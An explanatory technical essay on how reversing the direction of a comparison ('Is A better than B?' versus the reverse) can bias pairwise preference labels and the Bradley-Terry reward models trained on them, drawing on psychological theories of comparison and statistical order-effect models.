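# Direction-of-comparison effects in pairwise preference data for reward models

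## Directed comparisons and the labels that train reward models

A reward model is an AI model that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. It learns from preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person or an AI system judged to be better. The comparison behind each label usually has a direction, either A with B or B with A. People sometimes give different verdicts in the two directions, even though the comparisons are logically equivalent. When they do, the label reflects the phrasing of the question as well as the quality of the answers.

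Take a user who wants to know how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A is one line: six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water. Answer B runs to three paragraphs, gives a range of five to seven minutes, and explains how the size of the egg and the altitude change the time. A developer who wants to know which answer is better could ask a rater in at least four ways:

1. Is A better than B?
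2. Is B better than A?
3. Which is better?
4. Where does the pair fall on a scale from "A is much better than B" to "A is much worse than B"?

A consistent rater who prefers the short answer says yes to the first question, no to the second and "A" to the third, and picks a point in the upper half of the scale. Except for ties, the reply to any one of these questions determines which answer wins under the other three.

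In "Is A better than B?", A is the subject of the comparison and B is the referent, the item the rater compares it with. "Is B better than A?" reverses these roles. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, used these terms for statements of the form "a is like b" and argued that such a statement is not generally equivalent to its converse. For example, people say that the son resembles the father, but seldom the reverse. Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995), in *Asking comparative questions*, extended the idea from similarity to evaluation. They asked questions such as whether tennis is more or less exciting than soccer, and found that reversing the question could change people's answers. Some psychologists call the subject the "target", as in *Hiking the Hypothetical Trail in Two Directions*, an article on research traditions that always make a comparison in the same direction.

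A direction effect is a change in the preference label caused by swapping the subject and the referent. The first two questions about the egg are directed because their wording makes one answer the subject. "Which is better?" is undirected. The scale in the fourth question is also directed, with A as the subject at every point, including those where A is the worse answer.

Real annotation systems use several of these forms. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a paper on training language models against several criteria at once, uses the fourth question almost word for word. Its AI judge scores each pair from 4 (the first response is much better than the second) down to 0 (the first is much worse). The judge prompt in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) is closer to the third question. The judge explains its view and then prints the letter for the better assistant, or a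 separate letter for a tie.

Other formats are harder to classify. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave human annotators six graded statements, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to "Response 2 is much better than Response 1", plus an option for pairs in which neither response was valid. Each response is the subject of the three statements in which it wins. An annotator who reads the whole list sees both directions before choosing, so it is unclear which direction, if any, the annotator follows while comparing. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert shows a similar five-point scale in symbols (A>>B, A>B, tie, B>A, B>>A) and remarks that the effect of subtle interface changes on users is not well studied.

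### Direction and position

The place where an answer appears can also tilt a comparison. A rater may favour the answer on the left, or the one they read last, however the developer words the question. A position effect is a change in the label that comes from where or when an answer appears. Since either answer can be the subject and either can come first, there are four possible set-ups:

| | A appears first | B appears first |
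|---|---|---|
| **A is the subject** | Display A, then B. "Is A better than B?" | Display B, then A. "Is A better than B?" |
| **B is the subject** | Display A, then B. "Is B better than A?" | Display B, then A. "Is B better than A?" |

Each letter refers to the same answer wherever it appears on the screen, so A is always the one-line reply about the egg. Within a column, only the subject of the comparison changes, so a difference between the two rows is a direction effect. Within a row, only the display changes, so a difference between the columns is a position effect.

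Developers tend to fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells. They usually label answers by position, so "Response 1" means whichever answer comes first, and a one-way scale makes Response 1 the subject. If they swap the two answers, the short reply changes from being first and the subject to being second and the referent.

Suppose raters choose A 60% of the time in the top-left cell and 50% of the time in the bottom-right. The ten-point difference could come entirely from A being the subject, entirely from A coming first, or from a 15-point advantage for the subject combined with a 5-point penalty for the answer in first place. All three explanations fit the two numbers, and only data from the other two cells could distinguish them.

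The judge in *Back to Blackwell* evaluates each pair of responses ten times. For five of those runs, the experimenters swapped the responses and reversed the resulting scores (so that a 4 counts as a 0) before averaging. The paper presents this as a remedy for positional bias, but the prompt always takes the first response as the subject, so the swap also reverses the direction of comparison. If the two sets of five runs disagreed, the cause could be position, direction or both.

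Survey researchers faced the same difficulty much earlier. In *Comparative judgments as a function of the direction of comparison*, Wänke (1996) pointed out that most studies of direction had put the subject first and the referent second, and then separated direction from word order. The direction effect appeared even when the referent came first, and word order had no systematic effect of its own. This is good evidence that direction can matter independently of word order. It is weaker evidence about position effects in annotation, because swapping two names in a survey question is a much smaller change than swapping the order in which a rater reads two long answers.

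### From a label to a reward

These effects matter because of what developers do with the labels. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it in three stages: annotators compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer fine-tunes a language model to earn as much of the predicted reward as possible. Broken down further, it goes like this:

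1. The developer picks a prompt, such as the question about the egg.
2. A language model writes two answers to it. Developers prefer to use the model they are training, or a close relative, because the labels then concern the kind of answer that this model produces.
3. A human annotator or an AI judge compares the answers and records a preference, often with a strength such as "slightly better".
4. The developer reduces the record to a chosen answer and a rejected one.
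5. The reward model trains on many such pairs and learns to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
6. The policy, which is the name for the chatbot in training, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

The record of the question is usually lost at the fourth step. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the data vendor sent each pair to three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues coded the six statements from −3 to 3, took the three most similar ratings for each pair, and averaged and rounded them. They discarded pairs if those three ratings differed by more than two points or if the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The basic training objective then uses only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer from each pair. It doesn't include which answer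 was the subject or which came first, so if either fact helped to decide the label, the reward model can only treat the result as a difference in quality.

A direction effect can also change how strongly raters prefer a response without changing which response they prefer. Many developers discard the strength of a preference and keep only its sign, as Lambert notes of early RLHF work, so a shift from "slightly better" to "much better" doesn't affect their training. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of training that multiplies each pair's contribution by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. In that version, a wording that only makes raters more emphatic would change what the model learns.

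According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the whole procedure assumes, though developers rarely say so, that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators recovers the true signal when they disagree. A direction effect violates the second assumption, because two equivalent versions of the task produce different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues note that surface wording and presentation order can influence annotators' responses, and that a reward model should not learn these influences. They also grant that many comparisons probably do meet the assumptions, particularly when one response is clearly better. The egg answers are a harder case because a sensible person could prefer either one.

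### The Bradley-Terry model

Step 5 needs a rule that connects scores with wins and losses, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic sigmoid, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the short egg answer a score of 3 and the long one a score of 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that the short answer will win about 73% of comparisons. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, 2 gives 88%, and −1 gives 27%.

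The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 73% chance has odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which here is 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the score gap for every pair. Log-odds are often convenient because anything that favours one answer by a fixed amount can be added to or subtracted from the score gap.

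*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a recent reward model of this type, trained on pairwise human preferences. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If A scores 1 higher than B, a label for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a label for B gives a loss of 1.31. The label for B also has more influence on the scores, because it narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.73, while a label for A widens it with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. If 73% of the labels for this pair favour A, these effects cancel out and the gap stays at 1. The scores thus come to match the win rates in the labels, whatever produced them.

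The formula contains r_A and r_B and nothing about the question. Reversing the comparison changes the sign of the gap, and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z. So the model assumes that

P(A wins when A is the subject) + P(B wins when B is the subject) = 1

With a single wording, the probabilities of choosing A and B add up to 1 because a forced choice has exactly one winner. The condition above adds one probability from each of two wordings, so raters can violate it. If 73% of raters choose the short egg answer when asked whether it is better than the long one, the condition requires 27% to choose the long answer when it is the subject. If 35% do, the sum is 1.08 and being the subject is an advantage. If 20% do, the sum is 0.93 and being the subject is a handicap. Checking this requires many labels for each wording, since one verdict is weak evidence about a probability. It also requires keeping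 the answers in the same positions for both wordings, because if the subject always comes first, the sum measures the effects of direction and position together.

### Scalar reward models and pairwise judges

The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* is scalar, meaning it scores each answer separately. Its developers took a language model with 72 billion parameters and added a layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. To score the short egg answer, the model reads the prompt and that answer, without seeing the long answer or a comparative question. The gap between the two scores is the same whichever answer comes first, so a scalar model satisfies the symmetry condition by construction. However, it may have learned from labels that violate the condition, in which case its scores carry the tilt into every later use.

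A pairwise judge reads both answers in one prompt and picks the better one. The prompt has to put one answer first and word the comparison in some way, so position and direction can both affect the verdict directly. Wang and colleagues trained such a judge, called a Pairwise Justifier, on the same set of human preferences that they used for their scalar models. Its prompt asks which of the two responses is better, and the judge writes a justification followed by a statement that names the better response. The question is undirected, but the closing statement makes the winner its subject. In one variation, the researchers added a copy of each training example with the responses swapped and the label corrected to match, which they say also minimizes position bias.

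Pairwise judges also supply training signals for other models. *Back to Blackwell* uses the judge's averaged scores to train the policy, with no scalar reward model in between. Teams that cannot afford human annotation have an AI system label the pairs and then train a scalar model on those labels. Lambert reports that many groups new to RLHF leave out human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. A scalar model trained on a judge's labels can inherit the judge's sensitivity to wording. Swapping the answers at scoring time would not reveal this, because the scalar model scores each answer separately.

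## Psychological theory: why reversing a comparison could change the answer

Most psychological explanations of direction effects assume that people pay more attention to the subject of a comparison than to the referent. In some explanations, the extra attention goes to particular features that the subject has and the referent lacks. In others, it goes to a general impression of how good the subject is. For some pairs of answers, these two versions predict opposite effects.

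### The contrast model of similarity

The idea comes from research on similarity. Most theories of the 1970s treated objects as points in a space and similarity as closeness. Since distance is the same in both directions, A had to be exactly as similar to B as B was to A. Tversky proposed the contrast model instead, which describes each object as a set of features:

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

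- **s(a,b)** is the similarity of a to b, where a is the subject and b is the referent.
- **A** and **B** are the sets of features that belong to a and b.
- **A∩B** is the set of features they share, **A−B** is the set that only a has, and **B−A** is the set that only b has.
- **f** measures the salience of a set of features, or how much it stands out. Familiarity, intensity and informational content all raise it.
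- **θ**, **α** and **β** are weights of zero or more for the shared features, the subject's unique features and the referent's unique features. They can change with the task.

Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity*, give the example of a toy train and a real one. Most features of the toy also belong to the real train, but the real train has many that the toy lacks. Suppose the shared features have a salience of 5, the toy's unique features 2 and the real train's unique features 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then:

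- similarity of the toy to the real train = 5 − (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 6) = 2.2
- similarity of the real train to the toy = 5 − (0.8 × 6) − (0.2 × 2) = −0.2

The minus sign has no special meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The important result is the higher first number. The real train's many unique features reduce similarity a lot when it is the subject and only a little when it is the referent.

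Subtracting one direction from the other gives the general rule:

s(a,b) − s(b,a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

For the trains this is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The difference disappears if the two sets of unique features are equally salient, or if α equals β. Tversky expected α and β to be equal when the question is how similar two things are to each other, since that wording favours neither. When the question is how similar a is to b, people naturally focus on a, so α should be greater than β. This focusing hypothesis is a separate assumption, because the contrast model itself allows either weight to be larger.

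The evidence for asymmetric similarity is weaker than its reputation suggests. When Tversky and Gati asked people to rate pairs of countries, reversing the question moved the average rating by 0.42 points on a 20-point scale. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend the result to other pairs of countries and to animals, and got almost identical ratings in both directions. They found an asymmetry in ratings only when the same people rated both directions. FORRT's online record of replication attempts lists, in its entry *Studies of Similarity*, one replication of Tversky and Gati's work, from the large Many Labs 2 project of 2018. That replication failed, with an overall effect close to zero and in the opposite direction. It is therefore better to treat the contrast model as a source of hypotheses about preference than as proof that preferences depend on the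 direction of comparison.

Aguilar and Medin also discuss the possibility that people focus on the referent. To make sense of "a brain is similar to a corporation", for instance, a reader might start with the properties of corporations and ask which apply to brains. If people did the same when judging quality, β would exceed α and the predictions below would all reverse.

### From similarity to preference

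Shared features make two things more similar, but they give no reason to prefer either. Both egg answers tell the user to boil the egg for about six minutes, so a reader can't use that advice to choose between them. *Cancellation and Focus* (Houston and Sherman, 1995) proposed a model of choice in which people cancel the shared features and give more weight to the unique features of whichever option they start from.

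Englund and Hellström (2013), in *Beware how you compare*, describe the process as a kind of checklist:

1. The rater sets aside the features that both items have.
2. The subject's remaining features become a checklist.
3. The rater looks for each of them in the referent and doesn't find it.
4. The referent's unique features were never on the list, so they get less attention.

If the items have the same number of unique features, the subject will seem to have more, so it will look better when those features are attractive and worse when they are not.

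In *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt das Ergebnis von Vergleichsurteilen*, an article for survey researchers, Wänke (1993) applies the same reasoning to news coverage. People who compare newspapers with television think first of what newspapers offer, such as detail and a variety of authors, and then ask how television does on those points. They are less likely to think of pictures, television's own strength. People who compare television with newspapers start from the pictures. Wänke adds that people notice a missing feature less readily than one that is present, which helps to explain why they don't correct for the omission. The referent's unique features still count, but they get less weight or the rater is less likely to notice them.

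A little algebra shows what follows. Let u_A be the total value of A's unique features and u_B the total value of B's, with positive numbers for good features and negative numbers for bad ones. The weights α and β now apply to value instead of salience. Shared features add the same amount to both sides and drop out, so:

- preference for A when A is the subject = αu_A − βu_B
- preference for A when B is the subject = βu_A − αu_B

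The first minus the second is (α − β)(u_A + u_B). This gives the valence prediction that, if α is greater than β, being the subject helps A when the pair's unique features are good on balance and hurts A when they are bad on balance.

Suppose the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, and each answer has unique features worth +3. Whichever answer is the subject wins by (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 3) = 1.8. If each answer has unique features worth −3, the subject loses by 1.8. If A's are worth +3 and B's are worth −3, A wins by 3 whichever answer is the subject.

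To use the prediction, a developer must know which features raters have in mind and whether they like them. For example, a curious cook might like the long egg answer's explanation of the effect of altitude, while a hurried cook might consider it clutter. Making the long answer the subject would then raise the first cook's opinion of it and lower the second's. Wänke makes this point about surveys, where people associate different things with the same political party. Because such opposite effects can cancel out, an average over many raters could show no direction effect even though the wording had affected most of them.

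### "Better" and "worse"

Reversing a comparison can also change the adjective. The natural reverse of "How much better is A than B?" is often "How much worse is B than A?", which has a new subject and a new adjective. Yamagishi and Miyamoto (1996), in *Asymmetries in Strength of Preference*, built their focus shift model for this case. They call the preferred option A and the other one Z, and write the rated difference between them as

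D = αf(A_good) − βf(A_bad) − [γf(Z_good) − ηf(Z_bad)]

The model leaves out features that the two options share. It gives separate weights to the good and bad features of each option, and all four weights can change when the question changes from "how much better" to "how much worse".

One reason to expect a change is the compatibility principle, which holds that people give more weight to information that matches the form of the response. On this view, "how much better" should draw attention to the good features of the better option, and "how much worse" to the bad features of the worse one. Yamagishi and Miyamoto report that their participants' weights did not generally follow this pattern. Because the model has four weights for each question, it can fit a larger rating for either "better" or "worse", so it is more useful for describing results than for predicting them. The model is still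 useful for identifying a confound. If a developer gets different ratings from "How much better is A?" and "How much worse is B?", the cause could be the adjective rather than the change of subject.

### The sensation-weighting model

The psychologist Åke Hellström developed the sensation-weighting model to explain errors in perceptual comparisons, such as judging which of two lines is longer. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, apply it to judgments about which of two intervals lasts longer. The model doesn't break items into features. For preferences, it needs only the valence of each item as a whole, written ψ (psi):

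d = W_S ψ_S − W_R ψ_R + C

Here d is the strength of the preference for the subject over the referent, and a negative d means the referent is preferred. W_S and W_R are the weights of the subject and the referent. C is a constant that favours one role over the other by the same amount in every pair.

The formula is a shorter version of one in which people compare two blends. Each blend mixes the valence of an item with a reference level, ψ_ref, which is the point that feels neutral given what the person has been experiencing:

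d = k{[s_S ψ_S + (1 − s_S)ψ_ref] − [s_R ψ_R + (1 − s_R)ψ_ref]} + b

The s terms set how much of each item goes into its blend, k sets the scale, and b covers any other bias. Multiplying out the brackets gives W_S = ks_S, W_R = ks_R and C = (W_R − W_S)ψ_ref + b.

To find the direction effect, write the short formula once for each direction:

- A is the subject: d_AB = W_S ψ_A − W_R ψ_B + C
- B is the subject: d_BA = W_S ψ_B − W_R ψ_A + C

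Each line measures the preference for the subject. A consistent rater who likes A by some amount when A is the subject will dislike B by the same amount when B is the subject, so the two lines should add up to zero. Half of their sum is a measure of the direction effect:

(d_AB + d_BA) / 2 = (W_S − W_R) × (ψ_A + ψ_B)/2 + C

The direction effect is the difference between the weights, multiplied by the pair's mean valence, plus C. The total swing in A's favour between the two wordings is twice this. If the subject has the larger weight and C is zero, being the subject helps in a good pair and hurts in a bad one, and the effect grows as the pair's mean valence moves further from zero.

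The table uses W_S = 0.8, W_R = 0.6 and C = 0. Answer A is slightly better than B in both pairs.

| Pair | ψ_A | ψ_B | Result when A is the subject | Result when B is the subject | Direction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers | 3 | 2.5 | A wins by 0.9 | B wins by 0.2 | +0.55 |
| Two bad answers | −2.5 | −3 | B wins by 0.2 | A wins by 0.9 | −0.55 |

The subject always wins in the good pair and always loses in the bad pair. These weights exaggerate the effect for illustration, since Englund and Hellström estimated a gap of only about 0.07 when their wording fixed the subject.

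Averaging the two directions removes the effect. First reverse the sign of d_BA, so that both numbers measure the preference for A, and then take the mean:

(d_AB − d_BA) / 2 = (W_S + W_R)/2 × (ψ_A − ψ_B)

C cancels out, and both valences now have the same weight. For either pair in the table, this gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 in favour of A, the better answer. The cancellation works only if the weights and C are the same in both directions and the ratings are graded. A developer who recorded only the winner in each direction would have one vote for A and one for B, and would miss the small real preference for A.

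The reference level determines what counts as a good pair. Putting the full expression for C into the direction effect gives (W_S − W_R) × (mean valence − ψ_ref) + b. When b is zero, the effect changes sign where mean valence equals the rater's reference level. A rater who has spent the morning reading excellent answers may have a high reference level. Two answers that are good by ordinary standards could then fall below it, which would put the subject at a disadvantage.

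### The focal option and loss aversion

The consumer researchers Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson offered another account, which combines attention to a focal option with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In a directed question, the focal option is the subject.

Loss aversion can affect a comparison even when the person owns neither option. Suppose a shopper comparing two apartments treats the subject of the comparison as the starting point and considers switching to the other, and that losses count twice as much as gains. If each apartment has unique good features worth 3, switching means gaining 3 and losing 3, which feels like 3 − 6 = −3, so the shopper stays with the subject. If each has unique bad features worth −3 instead, switching removes one set of problems, a gain of 3, and adds another, a loss that feels like 6. The total is again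 −3. Loss aversion therefore favours the subject whether the unique features are good or bad.

Attention has a less definite effect. If it magnifies whatever the rater finds in the focal option, good or bad, the predictions match those of feature matching when the rater is thinking about unique features, and those of sensation weighting when the rater is thinking about the whole item. Attention would favour the subject in every pair only if raters looked mainly for reasons to choose the focal option.

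### Observations that would separate the accounts

Most ordinary pairs can't distinguish feature matching from sensation weighting, because items with good unique features tend to be good overall. Englund and Hellström say the two kinds of model generally make similar predictions, and they prefer sensation weighting because it is simpler. But the predictions differ when the shared and unique features have opposite valences.

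Suppose two thorough, accurate explanations each contain a different irritating digression. Their shared features are worth +5 and each one's unique features are worth −2, so each answer is worth +3 overall. In feature matching, the +5 cancels and the subject loses by (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2. In sensation weighting, with the weights from the table and a reference level of zero, the subject wins by (0.8 − 0.6) × 3 = 0.6.

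The next table gives the predicted effect of being the subject for each combination, assuming that the shared features outweigh the unique ones and that C is zero.

| Shared features | Unique features | Feature matching | Sensation weighting | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Good | Bad | Hurts | Helps | Helps |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Hurts | Helps |
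| Bad | Bad | Hurts | Hurts | Helps |

The middle rows distinguish feature matching from sensation weighting, and the bottom row distinguishes both from loss aversion. A test would need separate ratings of each item to confirm that the mixed pairs are above or below the rater's reference level.

In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges used mixed pairs of this kind, in which student government candidates or college courses shared good features and had unique bad ones, or the reverse. According to Hodges, earlier feature-matching studies found that the valence of the second option's unique features disproportionately influenced preferences. This favours feature matching over a general impression, provided that the shared features in those studies were strong enough to set the overall valence.

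### Identifying the subject

Hodges's summary also shows a weakness in the theory, which can fit almost any result if researchers choose the subject after seeing the data. The second option had more influence, so a feature-matching theorist would conclude that people had used it as the subject. If the first option had been more influential, the same theorist could have concluded that the first was the subject.

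Tversky made an inference of this sort in the original article. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, people heard two Morse code signals in a row and said whether they were the same. Nothing in the task made either signal the subject. People said "same" more often when the shorter signal came first. Tversky assumed that longer signals are more prominent and that the focusing hypothesis is true, and inferred that listeners had compared the first signal with the second. This interpretation is reasonable, but because it assumes the focusing hypothesis, the data can't also test it. Englund and Hellström call this kind of argument circular. They add that even explicitly telling people to compare A with B doesn't guarantee that they use A as the subject.

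Their proposed solution is to estimate the weights:

1. Ask people to rate each item separately, which gives its valence.
2. Ask them to compare many pairs, and record how strongly they prefer one item to the other.
3. Use linear regression to find the values of W_S, W_R and C that best predict the comparisons from the valences. If the subject is unknown, label the items by position instead.
4. Treat the item with the larger weight as the subject.

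This avoids circular reasoning only if something other than the weights has already identified the subject. Englund and Hellström had such a check, because one of their answer formats named the subject in words and another used arrows that did not single out either item. The weights differed in the worded format and were about equal in the arrow format.

When the wording doesn't set a direction of comparison, a difference in weights is harder to interpret. The sensation-weighting model was originally developed for order in time and space, and a larger weight could reflect an item's position instead of its role as the subject. Englund and Hellström leave it to future research to determine whether the weights are a valid sign of direction.

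The method also needs pairs of varied quality. If every pair has the same mean valence, then (W_S − W_R) times that valence is a constant, and the regression can't distinguish it from C. Comparisons between uniformly good answers could show that the subject has an advantage, but not whether the advantage would become a disadvantage for bad answers.

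## Statistical theory: what a direction effect does to a Bradley-Terry reward model

How a direction effect changes a scalar reward model's scores depends on how the developer assigned the roles of subject and referent. If the roles were assigned at random, the effect acts as noise and mostly makes answers look closer in quality than they are. If one source's answers are always the subject, the whole effect can show up in that source's scores as a difference in quality.

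### Adding direction to the model

In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for an advantage of coming first. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give two typical uses: taste tests, where people may prefer a sample because it came first, and sport, where teams tend to win more often at home. Applied to direction, the model is

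log-odds that the subject wins = r_S − r_R + δ

Here r_S and r_R are the scores of the subject and the referent, and δ is the order parameter. A positive δ raises the probability that the subject is preferred, a negative δ lowers it, and δ = 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Butler and Whelan write the same model as a multiplication. If each item has a strength π = e^r, and γ = e^δ, then

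P(subject wins) = γπ_S / (γπ_S + π_R)

A δ of 0.5 therefore multiplies the subject's odds by about 1.65, whatever the two answers are. In percentage points, the effect is largest when the two answers have similar rewards. If their rewards are equal, a δ of 0.5 raises the subject's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If the subject's reward is 3 higher, its chance rises only from 95% to 97%.

You can work out δ for a pair from two win rates, one with each answer as the subject. Suppose 73% of raters choose the short egg answer when it is the subject, and 35% choose the long one when that is the subject. The log-odds are 0.99 and −0.62. δ has the same sign in both, while the score gap has opposite signs, so half their sum is δ, about 0.19, and half their difference is the score gap, about 0.81.

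The notation for δ varies between published analyses, so it needs checking before a value is reused. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) adds α/2 to the log-odds of the chess player with the white pieces, so α is twice δ. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) adds the order-effect parameter to the second item's score, so a positive value lowers the first item's chance of winning.

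The same approach can separate direction from position. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) replaces the single home advantage with a set of covariates, which describe the circumstances of each comparison. With one covariate for direction and one for position, the model becomes

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + δx + λz

where x is 1 if A is the subject and −1 if B is, z is 1 if A appears first and −1 if B does, and λ is the position effect. If the subject always comes first, x and z are equal in every comparison and the data can determine only the sum δ + λ.

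Recent models of AI judges usually contain a single order term. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates one for each judge, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds another term for a judge's affinity for particular models, such as itself. Both call the order term a position effect or position bias. If a judge's prompt also makes the first answer the subject of the comparison, the estimate includes any direction effect.

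### Effects that change sign

Englund and Hellström object that a constant δ cannot favour the subject in some comparisons and the referent in others. Their participants tended to favour the subject when both items were attractive and the referent when both were unattractive. A single δ can hide this pattern. If the subject wins 62% of comparisons between equally good answers and 38% of comparisons between equally bad ones, an analyst with equal numbers of each will find that the subject wins 50% overall and estimate δ as zero.

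One solution is to give each item its own order effect. Butler and Whelan do this for sport by treating a team at home and the same team away as two separate competitors. For answers, this means one score s for the role of subject and another score t for the role of referent:

log-odds that the subject wins = s_S − t_R

An answer's advantage from being the subject is then s − t, which can be positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. But every answer needs two scores. Butler and Whelan remark that a single home advantage often fits sports results, though perhaps only because there is too little data to show that teams differ. Preference datasets have even less data per answer when each answer appears in only one pair.

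Glickman's model needs just one extra parameter, because it makes the order effect depend on the average strength of the two competitors. The idea comes from chess, where strong players may be better at exploiting the first move. Glickman looked for this in 11,802 tournament games that ended in a win for one side, and found at most a slight rise in White's advantage among the strongest players. For directed comparisons, the model is

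log-odds that the subject wins = r_S − r_R + δ₀ + δ₁ × (r_S + r_R)/2

With δ₀ = 0 and δ₁ = 0.2, the direction effect is +0.5 for a pair with a mean score of 2.5 and −0.5 for a pair with a mean score of −2.5. In general, it changes sign where the mean score equals −δ₀/δ₁.

This formula is equivalent to the sensation-weighting model, with log-odds in place of rated preference. Collecting terms gives the subject's score a weight of 1 + δ₁/2 and the referent's a weight of 1 − δ₁/2, so δ₁ is the difference between the two weights divided by their average. That ratio is about 0.1 in Englund and Hellström's estimates. If it carried over to preference labels, a pair's mean score would have to be about 5 points from the turning point to produce a direction effect of 0.5. That is a large distance, since a gap of 3 points between two answers gives a 95% win rate. The conversion from graded ratings to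 choices is rough, but it suggests the effect could be small for most pairs.

To fit this model, a developer would also need to know how good each answer is in absolute terms. Reward models train on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the model's predictions for those comparisons, so a mean score of 2.5 on one prompt may not represent the same quality as 2.5 on another. The developer could solve this by collecting separate ratings of each answer and using the mean rating in place of (r_S + r_R)/2.

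### What the reward model learns when direction is random

Let Δ be the true score gap, r_A − r_B, and suppose each answer is the subject half the time, with a constant δ.

1. When A is the subject, A wins with probability σ(Δ + δ).
2. When B is the subject, B wins with probability σ(−Δ + δ), so A wins with probability σ(Δ − δ).
3. Across all the labels, A wins with probability ½[σ(Δ + δ) + σ(Δ − δ)].

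The reward model trains on the pooled labels, so the gap it learns is the log-odds of A's average win rate over the two directions. If Δ = 1 and δ = 0.5, A wins 81.8% of the time as the subject and 62.2% as the referent, for an average of 72.0%. Without a direction effect, A would win 73.1% of the time. The reward model therefore learns a gap of about 0.94, the log-odds of 72.0%, instead of 1.

The effects in the two directions don't cancel because the sigmoid curve flattens as it rises. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises A's win rate by 8.7 percentage points, while subtracting 0.5 lowers it by 10.9. Averaging the log-odds would give (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, the correct gap. This is why averaging works for graded ratings in the sensation-weighting model but not for win-or-lose labels. To average log-odds, a developer would need enough labels to estimate a separate win rate for each direction.

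Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out the size of the shrinkage for position effects, and the same algebra applies to direction. Let D be the subject's win rate minus the referent's when the two answers are equally good, which works out as tanh(δ/2). Small gaps then shrink by a factor of 1 − D², also written sech²(δ/2). For δ = 0.5, D is about 0.24 and the factor is 0.94. The shrinkage stays mild until the direction effect is large:

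| δ | Subject's win rate between equal answers | Small gaps shrink by a factor of | A true gap of 1 becomes | A true gap of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.83 |

Liu and colleagues also tested the formula on real AI judges. They estimated each judge's position effect from one set of questions. On a separate set, they measured how strongly the judge's choices responded to differences in quality, first ignoring position and then allowing for it. They could compute the ratio of the two measurements for 15 judges, and the ratios closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. For one judge, Llama-4-Scout, the measured response rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when they allowed for position. The results show that the formula fits real judges well, although the experiment didn't separate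 position from direction.

One of the other judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, showed an extreme effect, choosing the first answer in more than 99% of matched comparisons. If a judge always picked the subject, its labels would show only which answer was the subject, and no finite δ would fit them.

With equal numbers of comparisons in each direction, the better answer still wins more than half the labels, so the reward model can still rank answers correctly. But it may get the distances between them wrong, and rescaling the rewards would not fix this because large and small gaps shrink by different factors. Cai and colleagues point out that order-averaged labels therefore generally fit no single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Take three answers with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let δ = 1. The labels imply a gap of 0.80 between the first and second answers and 0.80 between the second and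 third, but 1.67 between the first and third. This mismatch of 0.07 is small enough that noise in the labels could easily hide it.

Differences between raters could matter more. If a developer uses a judge with δ = 2 for coding prompts and one with δ = 0.5 for essays, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.45 in coding and 0.94 in essays. The reward model would then give the policy about half as much reward for the same improvement in code as in essays. A developer could also wrongly conclude that the first judge is insensitive to quality. On judgments from the UltraFeedback dataset, Liu and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity to quality when they ignored position, and 15th when they allowed for it.

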